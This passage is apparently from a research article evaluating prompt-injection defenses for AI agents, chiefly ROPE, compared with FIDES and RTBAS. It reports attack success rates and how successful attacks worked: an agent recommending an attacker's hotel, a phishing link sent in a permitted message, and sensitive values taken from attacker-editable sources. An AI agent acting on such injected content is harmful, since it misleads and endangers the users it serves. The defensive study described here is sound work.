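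A weak policy permits something harmful even though the labels are right. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ROPE's rules and made only two of them looser than the defaults across 60 tasks. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rules instead, it loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Forbidding the model to loosen any default brought the rate to zero with every model tested, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks when one of the cheaper models wrote the rules.

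Some attacks cause harm where the system does not check. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE on two benchmarks. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel to the user, which involves no tool call. In 21, the harm came from the content of a permitted action, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let a source that the attacker could edit supply a sensitive value. The correct value and the attacker's have the same origin, as Bob's two possible addresses do, so no label based on origin can distinguish them.

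### Legitimate uses of marked data

FIDES is a real counterpart of taint tracking. Software keeps the labels where the attacker can't change them, a model's output takes the label of everything it read, and ordinary code checks each call. FIDES also covers how a document influences the agent's next step, which the processor version does not, although an outsider might still learn something from the order of the tool calls. RTBAS and Context-to-Execution Integrity meet the same premises by removing text from the prompt before the model decides. ROPE is a counterpart of only the first and last steps, because it marks sources and checks values but does not follow the data in between. All four depend on correct labels, as taint tracking does.

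This protection blocks legitimate actions far more often in agents than in C programs. A C program rarely needs to jump to an address that came from its input, so Suh and colleagues could forbid such jumps without any false alarms. But users often want an agent to act on an address, an amount or an account number that it finds in someone else's document. In 83 of 411 runs without any attack, ROPE blocked a legitimate value because it appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.
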